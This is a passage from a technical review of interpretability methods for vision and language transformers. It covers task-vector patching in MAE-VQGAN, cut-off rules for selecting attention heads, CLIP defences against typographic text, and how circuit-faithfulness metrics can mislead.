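| Split | One-shot | REINFORCE | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |
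| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

REINFORCE never does worse, but two small gains and two ties are not much evidence of an improvement.

The choice of checkpoint may also have helped. With 600 steps and a checkpoint every 50, there were 12 to choose from. Hojel and colleagues chose the one that did best on "a held-out test set", but they don't say whether the reported results include images from that set. They do say that the methods for finding task vectors used only training images, which suggests that the checkpoint was chosen on different images from those behind the reported results. If the images overlapped, the reported scores would be slightly too good, which could matter for a gain of 0.015.

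On the other three tasks, the improvement is too large and consistent for these explanations. Errors fell by 33% for low light, 27% for colourisation and 13% for in-painting, and fell in every split. But the task vectors drew on much more information than the one-shot prompt. The prompt contains a single example, and Hojel and colleagues note that the model's success depends heavily on which example it gets. The task vectors average the activations from 100 prompts, and the search also used the correct outputs for ten images.

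For the three image-restoration tasks, the search also optimised the same pixel error that the table reports. Cautious, blurred outputs score well on this measure when the right colours are uncertain, and Hojel and colleagues noticed that some of their images looked muted or blurry. So the lower errors don't necessarily mean that people would prefer the pictures.

Adding an example back to the patched model made little difference. In-painting improved from 0.480 to 0.454, while segmentation fell from 0.353 to 0.346, and low light and colourisation also got slightly worse. This supports the claim that the patches already contain most of the information the example would provide.

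Two further experiments produced only sample images. In the first, task vectors for low light and in-painting also worked on X-rays, with some blurring. In the second, Hojel and colleagues added the averages for in-painting and segmentation and subtracted those for copying an image unchanged. The model then drew masks for photographs with a missing square, and the masks had fewer holes than when it used the segmentation vectors alone.

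### The mediation baseline

Hojel and colleagues describe their causal mediation baseline in two sentences. They followed Todd and colleagues' method and selected "the top 25% of activations with the highest causal score across 10 images". This description leaves out three things readers need to judge the baseline.

The unit is one. An "activation" could be any of the three units they tried with REINFORCE:

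| One activation is | Candidates | Top 25% | Runs to score all on 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| a whole head | 512 | 128 | 5,120 |
| a head in one group of tokens | 1,152 | 288 | 11,520 |
| a head at one token | 31,872 | 7,968 | 318,720 |

Causal mediation most likely scored groups, since the greedy search also used them. But if it scored whole heads, the fair comparison is with the version of REINFORCE that also switched whole heads, and most of REINFORCE's lead disappears. On segmentation, REINFORCE would score 0.245 and mediation 0.230. On low light, mediation would do better, with an error of 0.825 against 0.942. REINFORCE would be slightly ahead on colourisation and far ahead only on in-painting.

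Hojel and colleagues also don't specify what input they patched when they scored the activations. Todd and colleagues used prompts with shuffled answers, but shuffling is impossible in a grid with only one example. Hojel and colleagues probably used the query alone, as in their main method. If so, many positions may score close to zero because no single patch can replace the missing example. The ranking would then be mostly noise below the first few positions, and ten images are too few to average that noise out.

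Third, they don't say whether they tried any share other than 25%, the only one they report. That share is far larger than in the method they were following. Todd and colleagues used ten of GPT-J's 448 heads, about 2%. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), which follows the same procedure in language models, uses the top 3%. Both add the selected heads' outputs into one vector and insert it at a single layer. Replacing a quarter of a network's activations is a much larger intervention, and here each unnecessary replacement can erase part of the query.

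The in-painting results hint at a problem with how the baseline's positions were selected. Mediation had an in-painting error of 1.750 when the positions were selected using ten in-painting images, but 1.225 when they were selected using two images from each of five tasks (the fifth was copying the image). The five-task set had the lower error in every split. A set selected for in-painting should normally do at least as well on that task, so the 25% set probably contained many positions that increased the error.

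REINFORCE and greedy search could both adjust how many positions they patched. REINFORCE can select any number of positions. For greedy search, Hojel and colleagues tried starting shares from 10% to 60% and between 14 and 20 layers, and chose 30% and 17 layers because these worked best. Both methods also tested whole sets of patches on the task, whereas causal mediation scored each position separately and then patched a combination it had never tested.

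REINFORCE also used more computation. If mediation scored groups of tokens, it took about 11,500 runs, and REINFORCE took 17 times as many. The extra computation can't explain all of the difference in results, because greedy search also beat mediation and may have needed far fewer runs than REINFORCE. Greedy search takes 1,000 runs to try 100 starting sets on ten images, and between 5,440 and 6,720 runs for each pass through 17 layers. Hojel and colleagues don't report how many passes the search made.

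A smaller experiment avoids the untuned 25%. Hojel and colleagues ran REINFORCE on Llama 2 7B, a language model, and compared it with results that Todd and colleagues had already published for their own method:

| Task | Ten examples | Mediation | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 88.0% | 69.1% | 86.3% |
| Present to past tense | 96.7% | 88.0% | 98.3% |
| Country to capital | 95.1% | 82.5% | 95.2% |

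Mediation does much better here, but REINFORCE is still ahead by 10 to 17 percentage points, so set size is less likely to explain the whole gap on images. The methods still differed in several ways. Todd and colleagues inserted one summed vector at one layer, while REINFORCE chose positions by how well the model then performed the task.

The image experiments show that patching average activations can make MAE-VQGAN perform a task without an example, and that REINFORCE finds much better positions than random choice. Mediation's ranking also seems to contain useful information, because the sets mediation chose for each task beat random positions on all four tasks, although the random sets matched REINFORCE's in size, not mediation's. The single set mediation chose for all tasks beat random positions on three tasks but not on segmentation. Joint search may well be better than mediation, but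 the two methods also differed in set size and computation, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from testing positions together.

### What would be a fair comparison?

Tuning the set size would have added less than 1% to the number of runs. Scoring every position takes 11,520 runs, and then testing the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 positions on ten images takes another 100.

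Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used this kind of procedure on the language decoder of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 1,152 heads. The task was to name the letter inside a given shape in a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter. The researchers patched one head at a time on 200 pairs of inputs and ranked the heads by their effects. To choose how many heads to include, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together on another 100 pairs. They reported results only on 500 further pairs, where they also tested random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

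For the step that works out which panel to read, they chose 16 heads, or 1.4% of the total. Patching these heads' outputs at the word for the shape made the model read the panel indicated by the other run in 85.9% of cases. Patching random heads did so in at most 0.1%. Researchers can therefore find a very effective set by scoring heads one at a time, if they choose the size of the set properly. However, the experiment included no joint search, and the patched activations came from a specific matching run rather than an average over many images.

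The same design would work for MAE-VQGAN:

1. Give both methods the same 1,152 positions, average activations and query-only input.
2. Use one set of images to score or search, a second to choose set sizes and checkpoints, and a third to report results.
3. Patch mediation's top positions at each size. Do the same for the positions with the highest REINFORCE probabilities, so that the methods can be compared at equal sizes.
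4. Give both methods the same number of model runs, and repeat everything with different training images.
5. Include random sets of every size, and the query with no patches.

With 192,000 runs, mediation could score every position on 166 images instead of ten. Alternatively, REINFORCE could stop after 36 steps, which takes 11,520 runs. Comparing the methods at both budgets would show whether joint search is better at both or only when computation is plentiful.

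If mediation's best set scored 0.33 on segmentation with 40 positions, the published gap would mostly reflect the choice of 25%. The case for searching jointly would be much stronger if mediation's score stayed near 0.23 at every size while REINFORCE reached 0.35 with the same number of positions and runs. A ranking from regression on random ablations would help explain such a result, because regression also tests positions in combination but doesn't learn a set as it goes.

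### Task vectors since 2024

No one seems to have published a rerun of the MAE-VQGAN comparison with a tuned set size. The model is still in use. Both *PANICL* and *PromptHub* (2026) improve its answers by giving it several examples instead of one, without patching its activations.

Most later work on task vectors moved to models that combine images and text. In *Multimodal Task Vectors Enable Many-Shot Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Mitra and colleagues (2024) adapted the REINFORCE search to the heads of models such as Qwen-VL, so that the models could use more examples than fit in one prompt. Qwen-VL uses 256 tokens for each image and accepts 8,192 in total, so 32 images leave no room for a question. Huang and colleagues run the model on small batches of examples, average each head's activation at the last token, and patch the averages into selected heads when the model answers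 a new question.

They also used one set of examples to compute the averages and another, in the exact format of the later questions, to choose which heads to patch. Hojel and colleagues had largely combined these two steps. If the averages come from prompts with four examples but the new questions have none, the best heads for inserting the averages may differ. *Differentially Private Multimodal In-Context Learning* (2026) still uses this three-step procedure.

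Other studies change how the heads are chosen or weighted. *Where and What Matters* (2025) picks locations by how much each head's activation shifts when examples are added to the prompt, and uses reinforcement learning only to decide which stored activations to insert there. Locations can be chosen quickly this way, but a large shift doesn't prove that the model uses the activation. *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) learns a weight for each head, so heads can contribute to different degrees instead of being either included or excluded.

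How task vectors work is still poorly understood, according to *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Its main conjecture is that, in language models, a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If that is right, averaging over many prompts would be like giving the model a blend of many examples, which would be consistent with MAE-VQGAN's task vectors beating a single example on three of the four tasks.

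The closest recent work on vision transformers alone is *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026). It records the class token after each of the 24 layers of two frozen encoders, DINOv3 and a masked autoencoder. It then uses vector arithmetic on the representations of example images to extract a vector for the transformation the images demonstrate, and uses that vector to guide a separately trained image generator. Comparisons with raw pixels and an encoder with random weights help rule out simple visual similarity as the explanation. But the vector goes into the generator, not back into the encoder, so the method can show that the class token contains information about the transformation but not that the encoder uses it. *TaskVICL* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reads a model's internal states without patching them, and uses them to choose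 examples for the prompt.

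## Where is the line drawn between selected and unselected components?

When Hojel and colleagues used causal mediation, they selected the top 25% of activations, a share that may have hurt the method's results. Every method that ranks components has this problem, because a ranking doesn't determine how many components to select. Researchers have to choose a cutoff rule, and depending on the rule, the same 144 scores can yield three heads or 36.

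### The rules in use

The last column shows how many of ViT-B/16's 144 heads each rule would select if none of them mattered for the task and their scores were normally distributed noise.

| Rule | Example | What it assumes | Heads selected from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | Top 25% | The same share matters for every task and model | 36 |
| Fixed number | Top 10 | The same number matters for every task and model | 10 |
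| Mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Important heads are rare and stand out | About 3 |
| Minimum effect | Recovered fraction above 0.05 | The scores are precise and their scale has a fixed meaning | About 17 with 50 images, almost none with 860 |
| Performance budget | Stop when clean accuracy falls by 1 point | The accuracy test covers everything the model should still do | As many as the model can spare |
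| Learned gate | Gate of at least 0.5 | Training closes the gates of irrelevant heads | Depends on the starting values and the penalty |

The first two rules never return an empty list. A fixed number at least keeps the list short in a large model, where a quarter of the heads may number in the hundreds.

The standard deviation rule selects heads that score more than two standard deviations above the mean. If the scores are normally distributed, that is about 2.3% of the heads, or about three of 144, whatever the mean and spread. The rule can never select more than a fifth of the heads, however the scores are distributed, so it can fail when many heads matter. For example, if 40 of the 144 heads score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.45, so the cut-off is 1.17 and the rule selects nothing.

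A minimum-effect threshold can return an empty list, but only if the scores are precise. If a head's recovered fraction varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.3, then with 50 images a head that does nothing has a 12% chance of scoring above 0.05. Comparing each score with its own standard error over images guards against this. Requiring 3.4 standard errors would leave about a 5% chance of selecting at least one of 144 irrelevant heads. Comparing scores with the standard deviation across heads would show how unusual each head is, but not how precise its score is.

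A performance budget is easy to understand, but it measures how many heads the model can lose, not how many it uses for the task. If the next 50 heads in the ranking do nothing, removing them doesn't reduce performance, so a budget alone would select them all.

Methods that learn gates search for components instead of ranking them, but they still need a cutoff. Nam and colleagues counted a head as helpful if it scored at least 0.5, and which heads met that cutoff changed from one fit to the next.

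### Dyslexify: adding heads until the budget runs out

Several groups have used different rules to look for the heads in CLIP that process text in images. In Dyslexify, Hufe and colleagues first used linear probes to identify the superimposed word from the class token. The probes' accuracy was low in early layers and much higher in the second half of the network. Attention layers raised it, while feed-forward blocks tended to lower it, so the team searched only the attention heads.

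They ranked the heads by how much the class token attends to text:

score = sum over images of (attention to text patches ÷ attention to all patches)

The score excludes the class token's attention to itself. If, on one image, 60% of the class token's attention goes to itself, 30% to text patches and 10% to other patches, that image contributes 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. A head with a split of 96%, 3% and 1% also gets 0.75, although far less of its attention goes to text patches.

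Hufe and colleagues computed the score on 10,000 photographs with text added at the bottom centre, so a head that always attends to the bottom of the picture would score well even if it ignored text. Such a bias doesn't seem to explain the score of the top head in ViT-B (layer 6, head 5). That head attended more to the image patches when a word appeared at a random place in the image, and many of the ordinary photographs that had the same effect contained watermarks or copyright tags.

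A few heads in ViT-B scored more than two standard deviations above the mean, all of them in the second half of the model's twelve layers. Noise would also produce a few such heads, but they would be scattered through all twelve layers.

Dyslexify doesn't use that cut-off to select heads. It works down the ranking as follows:

1. Ablate the next head together with those already in the set, and measure accuracy on images with and without misleading text.
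2. If accuracy on the attacked images has not improved, skip the head. After ten skips in a row, stop.
3. If accuracy on clean images is now at least 1 point below the original model's, stop and leave this head out.
4. Otherwise add the head to the set and go back to step 1.

Here is an invented example for a model that starts with 75.0% accuracy on clean images and 47.0% on attacked ones:

| Head tried | Attacked accuracy | Clean accuracy | Decision |
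|---|---|---|---|
| First | 52.0% | 74.9% | Add |
| Second | 51.5% | 75.0% | Skip |
| Third | 58.0% | 74.6% | Add |
| Fourth | 60.0% | 73.9% | Stop |

The final set contains the first and third heads. The algorithm never tests the fifth, even if removing it would have done no harm. Step 2 accepts any gain, however small, so a head with no real effect can be selected by chance.

The table shows the results for five OpenCLIP models. The last column is for a simple alternative that Hufe and colleagues also tested, which blurs the words found by a text detector.

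| Model | Heads selected | Clean accuracy, before → after | Attacked accuracy, before → after | Attacked accuracy with text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 (5.6%) | 74.4 → 75.0 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 384 (7.6%) | 79.8 → 79.5 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 512 (4.7%) | 83.7 → 83.4 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 640 (4.5%) | 83.2 → 82.6 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 |
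| ViT-bigG | 26 of 768 (3.4%) | 85.1 → 84.7 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 |

Hufe and colleagues report that Dyslexify selects at most 10.1% of a model's attention heads, but they appear to have counted 12 heads per layer in every model. The four larger models have 16 heads per layer, which lowers the highest share to 7.6%.

Blurring the added word gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model could regain if the word no longer affected its answer. In ViT-B, ablating eight heads brings accuracy within two points of the level reached by blurring. In ViT-G the gap is 11 points, so the algorithm probably stopped too early there, or the word also affects the answer through a path that the ranking missed.

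The budget protects only the abilities the experimenter measures. Hufe and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, but ViT-L also lost 1.2 points on a set of food photographs and 1.7 on a set of aircraft. The five models lost between 8 and 30 points on a word recognition test, which is good evidence that the selected heads read text but also makes the edited models unsuitable for tasks that require reading.

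### Scoring heads without labels

A head can attend to text without passing on the text's content, so the label-free method of Liu and colleagues accounts for each head's output. They trained a sparse transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to learn a separate set of features for each head (1,024 per head in ViT-B/16). They then scored the features in two ways and averaged the scores over each head's features.

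The **clarity score** measures how similar the images that activate a feature are:

clarity score = average cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of every pair of those images

A feature scores high when the pictures it responds to look alike, as they do for a Siamese cat feature. A feature for written words scores low because it responds to book covers, product labels and watermarks, which have little else in common. In ViT-B/16, two text features scored 0.23 and 0.27, and two object features scored 0.70 and 0.72.

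The **text attribution score** needs images in which the location of the text is known. Liu and colleagues shrank each image by a fifth in one direction and printed a word in the free margin, on a randomly chosen side. For each patch they calculated

attribution = attention to the patch × (what the patch adds to the feature − the attention-weighted average)

This is positive if more attention to that patch would strengthen the feature. After setting negative values to zero, they compared text patches with the rest:

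text attribution score = text average ÷ (text average + average elsewhere)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. A feature that responds equally to both kinds of patch scores 0.5.

The cut-off applies within each layer. The clarity version selects heads more than one standard deviation below their layer's mean. The text attribution version selects heads above the mean by some multiple of the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues chose that multiple using a small set of artificial attacks, so only the clarity version works without any examples of attacks.

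Setting the cut-off within each layer assumes that the layers contain similar shares of text-reading heads. In a layer of 16 heads where none reads text, noise would still put two or three below the clarity cut-off. The search also excludes all but the last fifth of the layers, so it could never select the ViT-B head with the highest Dyslexify score, which is in layer 6 of 12.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues suppressed late heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy on attacked images recovered. The rank correlation between the clarity score and this recovery was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 but only 0.40 in ViT-H/14. For the text attribution score, the correlations were 0.57 and 0.35.

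Both scores can also reflect features they aren't meant to measure. The clarity score depends on CLIP's vectors, which are similar for pictures that contain the same word. When every scoring image contained one of the same five words, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H/14. The starting values are lower here because this test used fewer images. Measuring similarity with DINOv2, which was not trained on captions, avoided the problem.

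The text attribution score may partly detect borders. In ViT-B/16, blank or solid borders ranked the heads almost as well as borders with words, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.57. In ViT-H/14, borders without text gave correlations of at most 0.175, so the score depends much more on text in that model.

### How the selections compare

Liu and colleagues compared their selections with Dyslexify and with Defense-Prefix, which learns an extra token for CLIP's text encoder instead of changing heads. The table shows average accuracies over five CLIP models, from ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, with four columns for attacks and the last for ordinary images.

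| Method | Disentangling | RTA-100 | PAINT | ImageNet-100-Text-D | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 45.6 | 55.1 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 67.8 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, rerun | 63.7 | 66.1 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 81.3 |
| Dyslexify, as first reported | 70.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | – | 81.0 |
| Clarity score | 82.4 | 69.9 | 70.9 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Text attribution score | 75.8 | 70.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 | 81.1 |

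The largest difference is on Disentangling, a small set of photographs of everyday objects with misleading sticky notes. The clarity selection scored 82.4 and the rerun of Dyslexify scored 63.7, but Hufe and colleagues reported 70.7 when they used more data to choose the heads. Liu and colleagues got 67.6 from another rerun in their earlier paper on a training-free method. Dyslexify's score evidently depends on the experimental setup.

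The clarity selection scores 11.7 points higher than the figures Hufe and colleagues reported on Disentangling and 1.4 higher on RTA-100, but 1.3 lower on PAINT. This label-free method is therefore clearly better on one small benchmark and about level on two others.

The Disentangling rows also seem to come from different numbers of images. The percentages fit 160 images for the label-free selections and the unmodified models, but 180 for Dyslexify. This probably doesn't explain the lead, because unmodified models scored lower on the smaller set, averaging 45.6% compared with 51.2% in the results Hufe and colleagues published.

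The comparison can't show whether the better result comes from the ranking or the cut-off, because the methods differ in both. Dyslexify ranks heads by attention and stops at a budget, while the label-free method ranks them by features and cuts off at a standard-deviation threshold. They also disable heads differently: Dyslexify zeroes a head's output to the class token, while the label-free method redirects the head's attention.

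The clarity rule sets no limit on lost accuracy, and in ViT-bigG/14 it lowered clean accuracy by 3.3 points. Dyslexify, which does set a limit, would have stopped long before that. Liu and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.4 points by adding a second cut-off that varies with the image. They measured the usual size of each selected head's output on images without text, and suppressed the head only when its output was unusually large. Averaged over the five models, this raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 81.4% but lowered accuracy on Disentangling from 82.4% to 76.8%.

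### Would random heads have done as well?

A rule that always selects some heads should be compared with random selection. For each model, Liu and colleagues drew 20 random sets of heads from the same late layers, each the same size as the clarity selection, and suppressed them in the same way. The table shows changes in accuracy in percentage points. The first three columns are for attacked ImageNet-100 images, and the last two are for clean ones.

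| Model | Clarity selection, attacked | Average random set, attacked | Best random set, attacked | Clarity selection, clean | Average random set, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | +18.6 | −5.1 | +11.8 | −0.4 | −11.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | +14.6 | −0.8 | +11.7 | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | +23.3 | +7.9 | +16.5 | −0.5 | −4.3 |
| ViT-g/14 | +18.5 | +4.8 | +16.4 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | +12.8 | −3.7 | +12.6 | −3.3 | −8.9 |

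The clarity selection beat all 20 random sets in each of the five models. A selection no better than random would do this about once in 21 tries in a single model, and almost never in all five. The clarity selection also reduced clean accuracy much less than the average random set did.

The best random sets achieved between 63% and 98% of the gain from selection, so a researcher who tried 20 random sets and published only the best could present it as a discovery. A single random set is also a poor baseline because the results vary so much. In ViT-bigG/14, they ranged from a loss of 45.6 points to a gain of 12.6.

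Comparing the selected heads with random sets of the same size tests which heads the rule chose, but not how many it chose. To test the number, a researcher can run the same selection procedure on data that doesn't involve the task. For Dyslexify's attention score, this would mean scoring the same photographs with no text in them and counting the heads that still exceed the cut-off. If three heads pass without text and four pass with it, the cut-off is too low to support a claim about any individual head.

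### Cut-offs rarely carry over to another model

In Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues used a minimum effect to decide which connections to keep. They set a separate cut-off for each class and model, measured as a change in the logit difference:

| Class | OpenCLIP | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 0.00046 | 0.055 |
| Tench | 0.00100 | 0.051 |
| Miniature poodle | 0.00046 | 0.016 |
| Standard poodle | 0.00046 | 0.063 |

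Across the 20 listed classes, the cut-offs range from about 0.0005 to 0.001 in OpenCLIP and from 0.016 to 0.07 in ViT-B. For zebras, the ViT-B cut-off is 120 times the OpenCLIP one. Using the ViT-B cut-off in OpenCLIP would probably remove nearly every connection, and using the OpenCLIP cut-off in ViT-B would keep far too many.

Most of the difference between the ViT-B and OpenCLIP cut-offs probably comes from the scale of the logits. ViT-B's logits come from a trained classification layer and can differ by several points. Żukowska and colleagues calculated OpenCLIP's logits as unscaled dot products, which lie between −1 and 1 if the vectors have length one. CLIP models usually multiply these dot products by about 100. Multiplying the OpenCLIP cut-offs by 100 gives 0.05 to 0.1, close to the ViT-B range.

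Expressing the cut-off as a percentage of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs would remove the problem of units. If the gap is 6 in one model and 0.06 in another, a cut-off of 1% is 0.06 in the first and 0.0006 in the second. But units can't explain why, within ViT-B, the cut-off for standard poodles is four times that for miniature poodles. The two classes may differ in how many connections contribute to recognising them, or in how confidently the model recognises them.

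Żukowska and colleagues chose the cut-offs to give the smallest circuits that kept more than 80% of the model's performance. Applying Vi-CD to a new model therefore calls for choosing new cut-offs by the same criterion rather than reusing theirs.

Cut-offs in standard deviations have no units, but they still don't transfer perfectly between models. The clarity cut-off of one standard deviation lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points in ViT-L/14 and 3.3 points in ViT-bigG/14. A limit on accuracy loss transfers more easily because it directly restricts how much accuracy can fall. Hufe and colleagues used the same 1-point limit and ten skips on a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions, changing only the images. On one melanoma dataset, accuracy under attack rose from 62.1% to 81.4%, while accuracy on ordinary images went from 84.1% to 84.4%.

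### Curves over set size

A single cut-off gives one result, which may depend heavily on where the cut-off happened to fall. A curve shows the result for every size of set. Liu and colleagues give three points on such a curve for their earlier method, which uses random directions in each head's output instead of learned features. They varied the cut-off in ViT-H/14 and tested each selection on RTA-100:

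| Cut-off, in standard deviations | Heads selected | Accuracy under attack | Answers matching the written word | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 53.4% | 42.0% | 83.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 66.5% | 27.1% | 83.9% |
| 1 | 15 | 76.3% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 75.9% | 14.0% | 83.2% |

The first four heads produce more than half of the largest gain, at about 3.3 points per head. The next 11 add about 0.9 points each, and the last nine add nothing. Reporting only the strictest cut-off would make the method look much weaker than it is. The cut-off matters little between 15 and 24 heads, where accuracy differs by four images out of 1,000.

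The number of selected heads is, by itself, almost no evidence that they read text. The search covered the last fifth of the layers, or about 96 heads. From normally distributed noise, the three cut-offs would select about 2, 15 and 30 heads, close to the 4, 15 and 24 that Liu and colleagues found. The evidence that these heads read text comes from the changes in accuracy.

Curves also let readers compare two rankings without a stopping rule favouring either. Suppose one ranking regains 15 points with five heads and 18 with 30, while another regains 8 with five and 24 with 30. The first is better at finding a few strong heads, and the second at finding the whole group. A single cut-off at five or 30 heads would show only one of these strengths. The tenfold advantage of Vi-CD over EAP-IG comes from such a curve. Żukowska and colleagues also plotted random removal on it at every size, as a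 chance baseline.

A curve can also reveal redundant heads that a step-by-step rule misses. Suppose two heads read the superimposed word and either is enough to mislead the model. Dyslexify ablates the first and restores it because accuracy doesn't improve. With the first restored, ablating the second doesn't help either, so Dyslexify selects neither. If the experimenter instead ablates every head in ranked order and keeps them all ablated, accuracy under attack stays flat after the first of the pair and jumps after the second.

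## How can one tell whether a selection, or a comparison of methods, is valid?

After using a cut-off on the scores to select a set of heads or connections, researchers usually check whether the set is faithful, complete and minimal. It is faithful if the model still performs the task when only the set works normally, complete if the model fails without it, and minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. A set can pass any of these tests for the wrong reason.

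### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Suppose a model can recognise a zebra with either of two stripe detectors, A and B, while head C has no effect on the answer:

| Selected set | Answer kept when only the set works | Answer kept when the set is removed | Members that could be dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | None |
| A and B | 100% | 0% | Either one |
| A, B and C | 100% | 0% | C, and either A or B |

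All three sets are faithful, but only the larger two are complete and only the smallest is minimal. No set has all three properties, because a complete set must contain the spare detector and a minimal one must leave it out. A looser test of minimality avoids this conflict by counting a head as needed if removing it does harm after some other members have been removed. B passes this test because the model relies on it once A is removed, but C still fails.

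*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures faithfulness with the formula for the recovered fraction, replacing the clean run with the full model, the corrupted run with an empty circuit, and the patched run with the circuit alone. A circuit that performs exactly as well as the full model therefore scores 1. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) applies the same kind of formula to models that combine images and text.

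A circuit can pass this test by favouring one answer whatever the picture shows, and the Vi-CD benchmark didn't rule this out either. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits for 100 ImageNet classes and scored each circuit only on images of its own class. In ResNet-101, which is not a transformer, the circuits averaged 94% accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, while the full model got 7% right. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits capture the concept well, but a circuit that leaned towards its own class would get the same result. A circuit that succeeds where the model fails also isn't reproducing the model's behaviour.

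The results on ImageNet-O make this second explanation more likely. ImageNet-O contains pictures of objects that belong to none of the ImageNet classes, so no picture in it can show the circuit's class. The circuits nevertheless scored 98% and the full model 81%, presumably because each picture's label is the class that models mistake it for. If so, the circuits made this mistake more often than the model did. Vi-CD did not run each circuit on images of other classes, which would determine whether this explanation is correct.

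Completeness is even easier to pass. The residual replacement study removed its circuits from a supervised ViT and measured how much of the task performance disappeared. The table gives averages over many circuit sizes:

| Set | Faithfulness | Performance lost on removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% |
| Neurons chosen with ordinary gradients | 23.0% | 95.2% |
| Random autoencoder features | 30.2% | 78.1% |
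| Features chosen with corrected gradients | 94.1% | 99.6% |

Removing random features destroyed 78% of the performance, and 90% in DINOv2. Neurons chosen with ordinary gradients look excellent when tested by removal, although they support the task no better than random neurons do. A claim that "removing the circuit breaks the model" therefore means little without a comparison with removing random circuits of the same size.

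The same study also tests whether the circuit's parts affect one another. It removes the selected features in one layer and measures how much the selected features in later layers fall. In the supervised ViT, the fall averaged 54.5% for the best circuits and 35.6% for random ones. This test can detect a circuit whose output is right but whose supposed internal connections are wrong, though here too random circuits produce about two-thirds of the effect.

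The usual test of minimality drops one member at a time and checks whether the circuit gets worse. A circuit can pass even when a much smaller one exists. Suppose head D alone can recognise the zebra, as can heads E and F together. A search that removes D first must keep both E and F, and the resulting circuit passes because dropping either head makes it worse. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that circuit research typically claims only to have found a sufficient set, not the smallest one.

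### The verdict depends on the test

A researcher who wants to measure faithfulness has to settle several details, and Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six:

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Level of detail | Whole heads, or each head's query, key and value inputs |
| What to replace | A component's entire output, or single connections |
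| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or an activation from another input |
| Tokens | All of them, or only those named in the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Where to intervene | In the circuit, or in everything outside it |

They compared seven well-known studies of language models and found that each differed from all the others in at least one of these choices.

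Miller and colleagues retested a famous circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues changed what they replaced, what they replaced it with, or at which tokens they did so, the result ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The version that best matches how the circuit was described, which replaced single connections at specific tokens, was among those with a median well above 100%.

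Even with one fixed method, the results varied greatly between sentences. The circuit matched the model on average, but the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Similarly, if a circuit in a vision model scored 20% on half the images and 180% on the other half, its average would be 100%, although it would match the model on none of them. Reporting the spread as well as the average would reveal this mismatch.

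Whether a test works on whole components or single connections can greatly change its result. In Vi-CD's simplified version of ViT-B, a first-layer head has 24 outgoing connections. If a search selects one of them but the test lets the head's entire output through, the test also includes the other 23. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this looser kind of test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits in language models by up to 85 percentage points.

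Adding components doesn't always improve a circuit's score. In one case in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), unfaithfulness (lower is better) rose from 0.267 with 31 connections to around 80 in a larger circuit. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit had a faithfulness of 3.48, compared with 1 for the full model. The residual replacement study caps such values at 1, which keeps them from inflating an average but hides the overshoot.

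Ablation and patching can also favour different methods. In October 2026, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave the language model Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C. Changing the strings from 50 Bs and 150 Cs to 150 Bs and 50 Cs shifted the model's preference between two answer words. They looked for the heads behind this shift and tested them in two ways:

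- share removed = 1 − |shift after ablating the heads| ÷ |normal shift|
- share reproduced = 1 − |normal shift − shift caused by patching| ÷ |normal shift|

The patches replaced the heads' outputs with averages from strings with the opposite counts. Unlike a recovered fraction, the share reproduced falls when a patch overshoots, so a patch that causes 125% of the normal shift scores 0.75.

They compared a search that scores sets of heads on both tests with a simpler baseline, using the same number of heads for each:

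| Order of the letters | Joint search: removed | Baseline: removed | Joint search: reproduced | Baseline: reproduced |
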